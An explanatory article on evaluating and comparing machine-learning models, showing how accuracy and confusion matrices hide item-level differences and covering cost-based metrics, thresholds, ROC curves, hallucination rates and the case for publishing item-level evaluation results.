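# Comparing machine-learning models: how accuracy and confusion matrices mislead, and what to use instead

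## What an evaluation records and what its summaries leave out

A machine-learning model learns its task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A classifier, one common kind of model, sorts cases into classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or flu, COVID or neither for a patient. To test a classifier, developers hold back some cases whose correct answers they know, run the model on them and compare its answers with the correct ones. They test chatbots and other large systems in much the same way, using exam questions or programming tasks as the cases. A standardized set of such cases is called a benchmark.

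Most of these tests are used to compare models. A hospital has three products to choose from, or a research team has forty versions of its own model and can keep one. The usual way to decide is to compare one score per model and pick the highest, which is also how leaderboards (published rankings of models) work. Often that is good enough, but the score leaves out most of what the test found, sometimes including the answer the buyer or the team needed.

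### The table behind every score

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers in most areas of AI evaluate systems. They score the system on each test item, which is a case paired with the answer that counts as correct. For example, the system might score 1 for a correctly classified image and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers then reduce these scores to a few numbers, such as percentage accuracy.

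Before that last step, there is a table with one row per test item and one column per model. For classifiers, *Boxer* (Gleicher, Barve and colleagues, 2020) lists its contents as the items, their correct labels, and each classifier's predictions. Together with the scores, these are the item-level results. *Comparing Classifiers* (Sabouri, Zolanvari and Haghighi, 2026) gives a small example with five patients and one diagnostic model. The table below uses that model as Model 1 and adds an invented second model.

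| Patient | Correct answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | COVID | Flu | Healthy |
| 2 | Healthy | Healthy | Healthy |
| 3 | Flu | COVID | Flu |
| 4 | Flu | Flu | COVID |
| 5 | COVID | Healthy | Flu |

A confusion matrix condenses one model's column. It counts how often each true class received each predicted class, so a task with three classes needs three times three cells. For Model 1 it looks like this:

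| | Predicted healthy | Predicted flu | Predicted COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually healthy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Actually flu | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Actually COVID | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Model 2 has exactly the same matrix, cell for cell, although the two models gave different diagnoses to four of the five patients. (The layout varies between sources, incidentally. The user guide scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*, which documents a popular Python library, puts the true classes in the rows and warns that other references may do it differently.)

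Many tasks have only two classes. One of them takes the name "positive", usually the one that people want to find, such as the disease or the spam, and the matrix shrinks to four counts:

- True positives (TP) are positive items that the model labels positive.
- False negatives (FN) are positive items that it labels negative, in other words misses.
- False positives (FP) are negative items that it labels positive, or false alarms.
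- True negatives (TN) are negative items that it labels negative.

An aggregate metric is a single number computed from many item-level results. For a classifier it is typically some ratio of these counts. The three most common are:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Accuracy is the share of all items that the model labels correctly. Precision is the share of the items it flags as positive that really are positive, and recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of all positive items that it finds. Many classifiers first produce a probability and assign the positive label only if that probability passes a threshold. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false alarms but increase misses, according to Google's machine-learning course, so precision and recall tend to move in opposite directions. A confusion matrix therefore describes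 the model at only one threshold, and it omits the probabilities.

### Three models on 1,000 cases

Take three invented models, A, B and C, and test them on the same 1,000 cases, of which 100 are positive.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| False negatives | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| False positives | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| True negatives | 820 | 820 | 870 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 91% |
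| Precision | 50% | 50% | 57% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Someone who looks only at accuracy will pick C, which isn't a safe choice on that basis. The matrices show that C is very different from A and B, but a reader will probably also conclude from them that A and B are interchangeable, which isn't safe either.

Turning the table into confusion matrices discards which items each model got wrong. A and B each miss 20 positive cases and raise 80 false alarms, but the matrices don't show whether these are the same cases. The extent to which two models fail on the same items is their error overlap, and here it could be anything from 0 to 100 shared errors. If A and B share all 100, they are interchangeable on this test. If they share none, at least one model is right on each of the 1,000 cases, and there are 200 discordant items, which one model gets right and the other wrong. A buyer would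 want to know which is true, because when the models share no errors, every error by either one shows up as a disagreement between them.

The matrices fit both situations equally well. A's column could be filled in more than 10¹³⁶ ways and still produce A's matrix. A better metric doesn't help. PyCM, the software library that Sabouri and colleagues present, offers over 150 metrics, but any metric computed from the matrix alone must give A and B the same value.

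Reducing the matrix to accuracy causes the second loss, because accuracy doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. C raises 50 fewer false alarms than A but misses 40 more positive cases. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so C finishes ten cases ahead. With 100 positives in the test, 101 different matrices give an accuracy of 90%, from no misses and 100 false alarms to 100 misses and no false alarms, so recall could be anywhere between 100% and 0%. A model that answers "negative" every time produces the last of those matrices and ties with A and B. Precision and recall show the difference, as do F1, balanced accuracy and explicit weights for each kind of error, though each of these makes its own assumptions about what matters.

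### How much the averages conceal in practice

The extreme cases above show what is arithmetically possible. Real models with similar scores may sometimes fail on mostly the same items. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (Panavas, Crnovrsanin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the opposite case with three systems that detect cars in images, all with an average precision of 0.5 (a summary of precision across thresholds). One finds the fronts of cars and the other two find the backs. This example is a drawing made to explain the point, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

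Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system for breast cancer screening that did better overall than six human radiologists. An item-by-item breakdown showed that the system had missed some cancers that all six radiologists had detected, and the researchers could not easily explain these failures. The overall score doesn't show these misses, which are a reason to use the system alongside radiologists rather than in place of them.

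In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied what happens when a company that rents a language model over the internet has to move to its successor. They tested three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 public benchmark items. They repeated each item 50 times per model because such models can answer the same question differently each time. They counted an item as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test.

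| Upgrade and test | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, instruction following | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol, olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol, instruction following | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In the last row, almost a quarter of the items changed reliably, some for the better and some for the worse. The overall score fell by only two points, which makes the model look almost unchanged. Xu and Wu found both gains and losses in all nine combinations of upgrade and test they examined. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because their procedure flagged no changes when they shuffled the version labels at random 1,000 times.

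The percentages are probably higher than they would be for benchmarks in general, because Xu and Wu picked tests where, for at least 35% of the items in a trial run, some model was right on some tries and wrong on others. Several better-known benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, fell below that threshold. Results have less room to change when models nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. Lower percentages on other benchmarks would not help a company whose product depends on the items that got worse.

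People comparing models want to know what the summaries leave out. In *Manifold*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) warn that summary statistics can lead to "a biased cognition". They drew up a list of questions with engineers at a ride-sharing company: which of two models has the higher accuracy, on which items one succeeds where the other fails, and on which items both fail. Only the first question can be answered from the summaries.

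### Why people use summaries anyway

Burnell and colleagues want developers to publish their item-level results, but they still call the use of aggregate metrics "understandable", because these metrics inform at a glance and make systems simple to compare. Ng, in *Machine Learning Yearning*, goes further and advises teams to settle on one number. He gives the example of two classifiers that look for cat pictures, one with 95% precision and 90% recall, the other with 98% precision and 85% recall. Neither is obviously better, so the team can't choose between them on these numbers alone. A single metric gives "a clear preference ranking", which lets a team that is trying many ideas sort the results quickly and move on.

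Reading every answer is not a practical alternative to summaries. A dozen models tested on 1,000 items produce 12,000 answers, and Panavas and colleagues point out that practitioners who go through individual predictions have to search thousands of them for patterns. OpenEval, an archive of item-level results that accompanies the position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. For many other benchmarks, outsiders can get only the averages. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) therefore uses averages to fit one statistical model to scores from many benchmarks, and describes item-level results as a promising next step.

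Summaries also have a decent record of ranking models, at least in image recognition. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that the order of models on ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress of the 2010s, carried over well to many other datasets. It also held on one that researchers had built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. The accuracies did not carry over, so scores can rank models correctly even when they poorly predict how often each model will be right on other data. The essay does not extend this finding to language models, where benchmarks combine many tasks and adding a weak model to the list can change the order of the leaders.

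*Position* (2026), a paper about claims to have the best model, accepts that average scores help engineers on a deadline find good models, and that taking the top-ranked one is reasonable for many applications. But it rejects the claim that the average proves the winner superior. MMLU, for instance, averages over 57 subjects, so a person who uses that average to choose a chemistry tutor may end up with a model that is weak in chemistry. By the same reasoning, C's 91% is a good reason to shortlist C, but not to install it before someone has looked at the 60 positive cases it missed.

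A careful comparison adds to the summaries rather than replacing them. The evaluators save every model's answer to every item and choose a metric that suits the purpose before they see which model scores best on it. They then compare the models answer by answer, check whether the differences are larger than chance would produce, and look for groups of cases in which a model fails. With many models or many tasks, they also test whether the trends and rankings hold when the set of models or tasks changes. They choose a model last, based on the cases it will handle in use and the consequences of its mistakes.

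## Keeping the results for every test item

Evaluators can compute an accuracy or a confusion matrix from item-level results in seconds, but they can't recover the item-level results from either one, as models A and B showed. Saving these results comes first because every later check needs all of them. If evaluators discard them, they have to run the models again, and a model they rent online may have changed by then.

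### What a missing file cost one team

Even people who build evaluation software can lose the results for individual items. In *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) present AuditKIT, a library for evaluating language models. To demonstrate it, they gave three models the same 100 items from SST-2, a test in which the model labels the sentiment of a text. They scored the answers twice, once by comparing the whole answer with the correct label and once by first extracting the label from any surrounding text.

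| Model | Whole answer | Extracted label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 93% |
| Llama-2-13b | 58% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90% | 96% |

The extraction changed which model won, although the models' answers stayed the same. Llama-2-13b had lost 33 points to formatting, which nobody could have discovered without the raw answers.

All three models had answered the same items, so checking whether the remaining gaps were larger than chance would produce called for a paired test, which compares two models item by item. Arora and colleagues couldn't run one because they hadn't kept the score for each item. They used a calculation based on the overall accuracies instead and found no statistically significant differences. Qwen made 4 errors and Llama-2-13b made 9, so from the accuracies alone we can tell only that the number of discordant items, which one model got right and the other got wrong,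 is between 5 and 13. Saving the item scores, 300 ones and zeros in all, would have given the exact number.

In another demonstration, the team compared a language model with three "pruned" versions, which had part of the network removed to save space. They kept each version's score only as a fraction of the original's. The most lightly pruned version retained 41% of the original's accuracy and a more heavily pruned one 73%, the reverse of what one would expect. The team suspects that the original scored close to guessing, which might explain the result and would mean the fractions tell us very little, but they hadn't kept that score either.

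### How rarely researchers publish item-level results

Burnell and colleagues have two complaints about how AI researchers report evaluations. Aggregate metrics make it hard to predict how a system will do in a particular situation, and researchers rarely release the item-level results with which others could find out. One of their examples is a face classifier whose 90% accuracy concealed a far higher error rate for darker-skinned women. They offer four guidelines:

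1. Break performance down by the features that might affect it, and explain how any aggregate came about.
2. Design benchmarks to test specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically, and annotate each item with its features.
3. Release every recorded result for each system on each item, including response times and traces of the system's steps where they exist.
4. Release the information about each item, including its correct label and annotated features.

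The first two guidelines take a lot of work, because someone has to decide which features matter and then annotate thousands of items. Following the last two mostly means sharing what researchers already have. These are worth following even without the first two, because other researchers can add the features later if they can get the test data.

Burnell and colleagues cite a finding that only 4% of papers in top AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. The figure comes from *State of the Art* (Gundersen and Kjensmo, 2018), which surveyed 400 conference papers from 2013 to 2016, so it is too old to describe current practice. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured something slightly different, whether published scores come with the settings that produced them. It examined about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark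 and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing.

Incentives are part of the reason. Burnell and colleagues note that researchers get little credit for cleaning and documenting their results. Many also fear that someone else will find flaws in their system or publish the next discovery first.

### What item-level results can reveal about a test

OpenEval, the archive that accompanies *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, gives an idea of what researchers could do if sharing such data were normal. It covers more than 160,000 items and 11 to 252 models per dataset.

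OpenEval's home page, *Item by item, toward the open science of AI evaluation*, has a sample record. In the test item, a user asks a chatbot to answer all the questions on a worksheet and complains when it answers only one. The record contains this conversation, the name and version of the benchmark, and the exact input that the model received, which can differ from the original item if an evaluator adds instructions. It also identifies the model (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) and its settings, such as a temperature of 0 (temperature controls how random a language model's answers are). Finally, it gives the full response, the score of 0.78, the name of the model that acted as judge (GPT-4o) and the checklist it used. Someone who distrusts GPT-4o's marking could have another judge mark the same response without running Gemini again.

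With many models per item, researchers can also examine the items themselves. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* uses two measures from educational testing:

item difficulty index = average score on the item across all models / maximum possible score

item discrimination = correlation, across models, between the score on the item and the total score on all other items

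The difficulty index has a confusing name, because a higher value means an easier item. Discrimination shows whether the models that do well on the rest of the test also do well on this item. Suppose five models get 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 of the other items right. If the three best models also get this item right and the other two don't, its difficulty index is 0.6 and its discrimination is +0.87. If the three worst models get it right instead, the difficulty index is still 0.6 but the discrimination is −0.87. An item that strong models fail and weak models pass is worth checking, since it may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key.

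The paper applies these measures to 567 items from MMLU and 1,000 from MMLU-Pro, its harder successor. On 144 of the MMLU items, the models averaged less than 20%, worse than guessing among four options. The average discrimination of these items was about −0.02, so their difficulty had almost nothing to do with what the rest of the test measures. MMLU-Pro had fewer items with low discrimination, but 373 of its items already had a difficulty index of 0.8 or higher, and items that easy do little to separate good models from one another.

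Both measures depend on the model pool. When researchers repeatedly drew new pools of 72 models from a set of 122, the new MMLU-Pro values had an average correlation with the original ones of 0.99 for difficulty and 0.97 for discrimination. But many of these models have similar training data, so they are not fully independent. With just A, B and C, a discrimination value would be based on only three points and be worthless. A small team is better off looking up values in a shared archive.

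The most striking result concerns bAbI Task 15, a test of basic deduction. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, among other facts, and asks what Emily is afraid of. All the items have this form, so if the test measured only deduction, it shouldn't matter which animal is the answer. The researchers used factor analysis, a method that finds items on which the same models tend to succeed or fail together, and sorted about 1,000 items into three clusters. The clusters followed the answer word almost perfectly:

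| | Items with answer "wolf" | Items with answer "sheep" | Items with answer "mouse" | Items with answer "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | 6 | 0 | 225 | 221 |
| Second cluster | 326 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Third cluster | 0 | 240 | 0 | 0 |

Some models probably lean towards particular animals. A model that tends to answer "wolf", perhaps because people often fear wolves, would do better on about a third of the items without deducing anything. The clusters show that a higher score on this test may come from a bias that happens to match more of the answers, and the overall accuracy doesn't reveal this. They don't prove that the models can't deduce, and the paper describes only "potential construct misalignment".

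### Scores need their settings

Item-level scores can still mislead if nobody knows how they were produced. Evaluators have reported MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evaluators used different harnesses, the software that gives a model the questions and scores its answers.

Every Eval Ever is a common file format for evaluation results, together with a public store that covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record lists who ran the evaluation, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the generation settings, the results, and whether higher or lower scores are better. It can also come with a second file that has one line per test item. Most of the store's contents come from papers and leaderboards, which usually publish only averages, so the store is less useful than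 OpenEval for item-by-item work. Many of the settings are also missing, and in 98% of the entries the platform that ran the model is unknown or unreported.

Where item-level files exist, they can expose faults that an average would hide. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford project that publishes its item-level results, and compared the new scores with the official ones. On one benchmark, the two runs contained different items because the data-processing software had put the rows in a different order. On another, the official answers from a model called Pythia were blank and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. The official average alone would have made Pythia look like a weak model rather than one that had returned no answers.

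### Two objections to publishing

The more serious objection is contamination. Once test items are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they were trained on the questions. This is a reason to be careful about publishing results, but saving them privately, such as on a hospital's own server, doesn't carry this risk.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that openness can help against contamination, since developers can filter out known items and outsiders can look for suspicious patterns. This is only partly convincing, because filtering depends on the developer's goodwill, and a suspicious pattern justifies investigation but doesn't prove contamination.

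The paper's other reply is that evaluators can hold back some of the items, restrict access to registered researchers, or publish after an embargo, though it concedes that its safeguards are not yet proven in practice. Holding items back seems the best of these because it also provides a way to check for contamination. A model that does much better on the public items than on equally hard hidden ones has probably seen the public ones. An embargo protects comparisons between models whose training ended before the release, but not later ones. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), warns that developers can use released items to generate similar training questions, so only withholding a large proportion of the items reduces the risk substantially.

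A compromise is to publish each model's score on each item, identified by number, without the questions. This would be enough to measure error overlap or run a paired test, but the bAbI finding required the answer words.

The other objection is the extra work, and the paper has a stronger reply to it. The models have already produced their answers, so releasing them requires no new runs, and shared converters can do much of the reformatting. Every Eval Ever has converters for three widely used harnesses. By contrast, Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning just the evaluations in their store would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a converter can't restore a setting that nobody recorded, and someone has to pay to maintain a shared archive. Evaluations of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, are harder still to share. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation"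 Digest* (2026) describes organizing these costly evaluations for reuse as the main challenge of the year.

### What to save

Much of the following list comes from *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators of language models from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The list also includes a few things that matter for classifiers. *Best Practice* calls summary statistics useful for headline comparisons but "insufficient on their own". The records for models A, B and C take up 3,000 rows, which fit in an ordinary spreadsheet.

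- A fixed number for each item, the item itself, its correct answer and the version of the test.
- Any properties of the item that might matter later, such as the hospital, the patient's age or the kind of question.
- The exact input that the model received, including instructions and examples.
- The complete raw answer and, for a classifier, the probability, so that evaluators can try another threshold later.
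- The score and the scoring rule. If another model acted as judge, save its name, its instructions and its full output as well.
- A separate row for each repeated run, because language models can give varying answers even at a temperature of 0.
- Different codes for a wrong answer, an empty answer and a technical failure. AuditKIT, for instance, records an unreadable verdict from a judge as an error and not as a score of zero.
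- The model's exact version and settings, the version of the evaluation code, the date, and the company or software that ran the model, since the same model can perform differently on different services.
- The purpose of the run (debugging, tuning or final test), so that trial runs don't slip into the final comparison.

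## Choosing the metric before comparing the models

Evaluators who have the item-level results can compute any metric. Some metrics rank model A above model C and others do the reverse, even though all are computed correctly. Someone therefore has to decide which metric fits the purpose, preferably before anyone knows which model scores better on it.

### A useless model with 90% accuracy

The model that always predicts "negative" matches A's accuracy of 90% but finds no positives. This is called the accuracy paradox, and it gets worse as positives become rarer. Sabouri and colleagues give the example of Huntington's disease, which affects roughly 1 person in 10,000. A program that labeled everyone healthy would be right 99.99% of the time but useless to a clinic.

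The standard remedy is a metric that gives the rare class more weight. The most common ones come from the same four counts as accuracy:

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Specificity is the share of negative items that the model labels negative. Balanced accuracy is the average of specificity and recall, so the 100 positives together count as much as the 900 negatives. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. A model with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 gets an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average would be 0.55. F1 ignores true negatives. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts and measures the correlation between the predicted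 and true labels on a scale from −1 to 1.

| | A and B | C | Always "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.57 | undefined |
| Specificity | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| MCC | 0.58 | 0.43 | undefined |

C leads A on the first three metrics and A leads C on the other four. Choosing the model that leads on more metrics would be a mistake, because the count depends on how many similar metrics the table happens to include.

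With more than two classes, evaluators must also choose how to average the metric. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, warn that micro-averaging, which pools all items, lets the common classes hide poor results on the rare ones. Macro-averaging computes the metric for each class and then averages the classes equally. In the earlier example with five patients, Model 1 was right about the one healthy patient, one of the two with flu and neither of the two with COVID. Its micro-averaged recall is 2/5, or 0.40, and its macro-averaged recall is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or 0.50. The macro average is higher because the single healthy patient counts for a third of it.

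### Working out the choice from costs

The ranking of A and C depends on how bad a missed positive is compared with a false alarm. Evaluators can put this into the metric directly. Let *m* be the cost of a miss and *f* the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that correct answers cost nothing extra:

expected cost per case = (*m* × FN + *f* × FP) / number of cases

On the 1,000 test cases, A's errors cost 20*m* + 80*f* and C's cost 60*m* + 30*f*. A's therefore cost less when *m* > 1.25*f*, meaning that a miss costs more than 1.25 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm leads to a $100 follow-up test and a miss leads to $1,000 of extra treatment later, A's errors cost $28,000 and C's cost $63,000, even though C makes ten fewer errors.

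The same calculation shows when neither model is worth using. Labelling everyone negative costs 100*m*, and labelling everyone positive costs 900*f*.

| Cost of a miss, counted in false alarms | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | Label everything negative |
| 0.75 to 1.25 | C |
| 1.25 to 41 | A |
| Above 41 | Label everything positive |

In this example, a hospital can choose a model without an exact figure for the harm of a missed disease, which would be hard to estimate. If its doctors agree that a miss is between 2 and 30 times as bad as a false alarm, A's errors do less total harm than those of C or either trivial option.

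A team that picks a metric without discussing *m* and *f* still chooses a ratio between them. Accuracy sets *m* equal to *f*. Balanced accuracy divides the misses by 100 and the false alarms by 900, so on this test it treats one miss as nine times as bad as one false alarm, even if the team picked it because it sounds fair.

The formula assumes that all misses are equally bad and that the last false alarm is no worse than the first. Neither assumption is quite true in a clinic. A flags 160 patients and C flags 70, so a clinic that can follow up only 100 can't use A as it stands, whatever the ratio. That clinic would do better to compare how many real cases each model finds among the 100 patients it ranks as most likely to be positive.

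### When positives become rarer

One in ten of the test cases is positive. In a screening programme for the general population, the prevalence (the share of positives) might be one in a hundred. Suppose both models keep the same recall and the same false positive rate, which is the share of negatives that a model wrongly flags (FP / (FP + TN), or 1 − specificity). Among 10,000 people, 100 of them positive, the results would look like this:

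| | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 40 |
| False negatives | 20 | 60 |
| False positives | 880 | 330 |
| True negatives | 9,020 | 9,570 |
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 96.1% |
| Precision | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.86 | 0.68 |

C now leads on F1 as well, although neither model has changed. The F1 ranking reverses at a prevalence of about 2.2%. Published F1 scores from tests with different shares of positives are therefore hard to compare, and a model that leads on F1 in a test set with many positives may not lead in a population with few.

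The cost calculation shifts too. A finds an extra 40% of the positives and wrongly flags an extra 5.6% of the negatives, and dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.139. For a prevalence *p*, A is cheaper than C when

*m* / *f* > 0.139 × (1 − *p*) / *p*

At 10%, this gives 1.25, as before. At 1%, it gives 13.75, so a hospital that uses a ratio of 10 should prefer A for the patients in the test and C for screening.

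Balanced accuracy stays the same because it uses only recall and specificity. This makes it convenient for comparing results across test sets, but a buyer who looks only at balanced accuracy won't notice that 11 out of every 12 of A's alarms are now false. In practice, recall may also change, because people in a screening programme often have earlier or milder disease than hospital patients, which may be harder for a model to detect.

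### Thresholds and ROC curves

So far each model has had a fixed threshold, and C's may simply be high. If a lower threshold let C find 80 positives with only 60 false alarms, C would beat A outright. The matrices don't show whether such a threshold exists, but evaluators who saved C's probabilities can recompute its matrix at any threshold.

Costs also determine where the threshold should be. If a case has probability *q* of being positive, ignoring it costs *q* × *m* on average and flagging it costs (1 − *q*) × *f*. Flagging is cheaper when

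*q* > *f* / (*f* + *m*)

When a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The common default of 50% is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when the model gives cases a 9% probability of being positive, about 9% of them are. Liu and colleagues cite research in which neural networks were accurate but far too confident. If the probabilities aren't calibrated, evaluators can try many thresholds on a separate set of labelled cases and keep the one whose errors cost least. They shouldn't use the 1,000 cases in the final test for this, because a threshold tuned to those cases will look better on them than on new ones.

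A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. A's matrix gives a point with a false positive rate of 0.089 and a recall of 0.80, and C's gives a point at 0.033 and 0.40. If C's curve passes above A's point, C can find more positives than A with the same number of false alarms. Changing the prevalence doesn't move the curve, as long as the cases within each class stay similar.

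Many papers reduce the curve to the area under it, the ROC AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is what guessing achieves and 1 is perfect. It is useful for checking whether a model can tell the classes apart at all, but it has weaknesses as a way to pick a winner:

- Two curves can cross, in which case each model is better at some thresholds. The area also includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that flags 80% of healthy patients.
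- When negatives vastly outnumber positives, a small false positive rate can still mean a lot of false alarms. A's rate of 8.9% sounds low, but it produces the 880 false alarms in the screening example. Liu and colleagues consider a curve of precision against recall often more informative in such cases.
- Only the order of the probabilities matters. If a model halved all of them, its AUC would stay the same, but a threshold based on costs would no longer work.

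Liu and colleagues also cite the statistician David Hand, who objects that the AUC makes hidden and possibly inconsistent assumptions about what errors cost.

Another way to avoid a single threshold is to keep the probabilities in the matrix. Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026), in *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights*, do this for models that predict which option a person will choose. An ordinary confusion matrix counts a positive case in the same cell whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. Theirs contains the average probability the model gave each option, broken down by the option people actually chose. They found that models with a similar overall fit could have very different matrices, so the better-known fit statistics did not show which options each model confused. Each cell is still an average, so very different individual predictions can produce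 the same value.

### Models that may decline to answer

A chatbot can also say that it doesn't know. Accuracy treats this like a wrong answer, since neither is correct, but a wrong answer may mislead someone. The testing firm Artificial Analysis separates the two in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge with 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version, gives these definitions:

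accuracy = correct answers / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model didn't get right, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all its answers are false. Artificial Analysis (2025) also reports a net score, which runs from −100 to 100. At launch, the test gave one point for a correct answer, subtracted one for a wrong answer and gave zero for declining to answer.

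Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported results for three leading models in October. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 in the table below can be calculated from its other two scores, and so can the numbers in the last column.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 48 | about 17 |
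| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 54 | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 46 | about 2 |

Each metric has a different winner. Opus answers the most questions correctly, Argon guesses least often on questions it can't answer correctly, and Carbon has the best net score. Here too, the harm done by wrong answers can decide between them. If one wrong answer does as much harm as *k* correct answers do good, Opus is best when *k* is below roughly 0.6, Carbon between 0.6 and about 4, and Argon above that. The net score uses a *k* of 1. Someone who checks every answer anyway might set it lower, but it should be far higher for someone looking up drug doses.

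GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest OpenAI model, guesses more than any of these. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for it, although only Claude Fable 5.2 had a higher accuracy. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 50% on the same version of the test. With an accuracy of, say, 68%, a model with a 59% hallucination rate would give about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions.

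A model that declined every question would have a perfect hallucination rate of 0%, so this metric has its own version of the accuracy paradox. The net score avoids this problem, but it can hide large differences in how often models answer wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports net scores of 42 for Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra on an older version of the test. Their accuracies and hallucination rates imply that Argon gave about 8 wrong answers per 100 questions and Astra about 19.

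Artificial Analysis (2026) combines the same results in two ways that rank Argon and Opus differently. Its overall ranking of models weights accuracy at 10% and the share of non-hallucinations at 5%, which gives Argon about 9.6 points from this test and Opus about 9.0. The net score, however, puts Opus ahead.

Metrics with the same name can also measure different things. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate at 4.2%, while Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% in the same month. The figures come from different tests, so they don't contradict each other, but a buyer couldn't tell which of two companies' models hallucinates less if one was scored on the first test and the other on the second.

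### Guidance, and the temptation to pick a winner

Researchers have criticized accuracy for decades. In *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms* (1998), Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi objected that ranking classifiers by accuracy assumes all errors are equally serious and the mix of classes is known. They recommended ROC curves instead. *Metrics Reloaded* (2024) is a guide to choosing metrics from an international group of image-analysis experts. Readers first describe their problem, including any class imbalance and whether some errors are more serious than others, and the guide then directs them to suitable metrics.

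Liu and colleagues give similar, more recent advice. They want evaluators to choose a metric based on the type of task, the structure of the data and the cost of errors, and to separate the metric they use to choose a model from those they use only for diagnosis. Experts still disagree about the best default metric. Some researchers whom Liu and colleagues cite prefer MCC to both accuracy and F1. A default matters less to a team that can estimate the costs of its errors, even roughly, because it can compare models by expected cost.

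The PyCM library alone has more than 150 metrics, so people can choose the one that makes their model look best. The seller of C could truthfully advertise its accuracy, precision and specificity, and the seller of A its recall, F1 and balanced accuracy. PyCM combines several metrics into two composite scores and, by default, reports a best model only if it leads on both. This makes selective reporting harder, but the composites are averages whose standard weights don't account for the consequences of errors at a particular hospital. Sabouri and colleagues call the result a suggestion rather than a definitive judgment.

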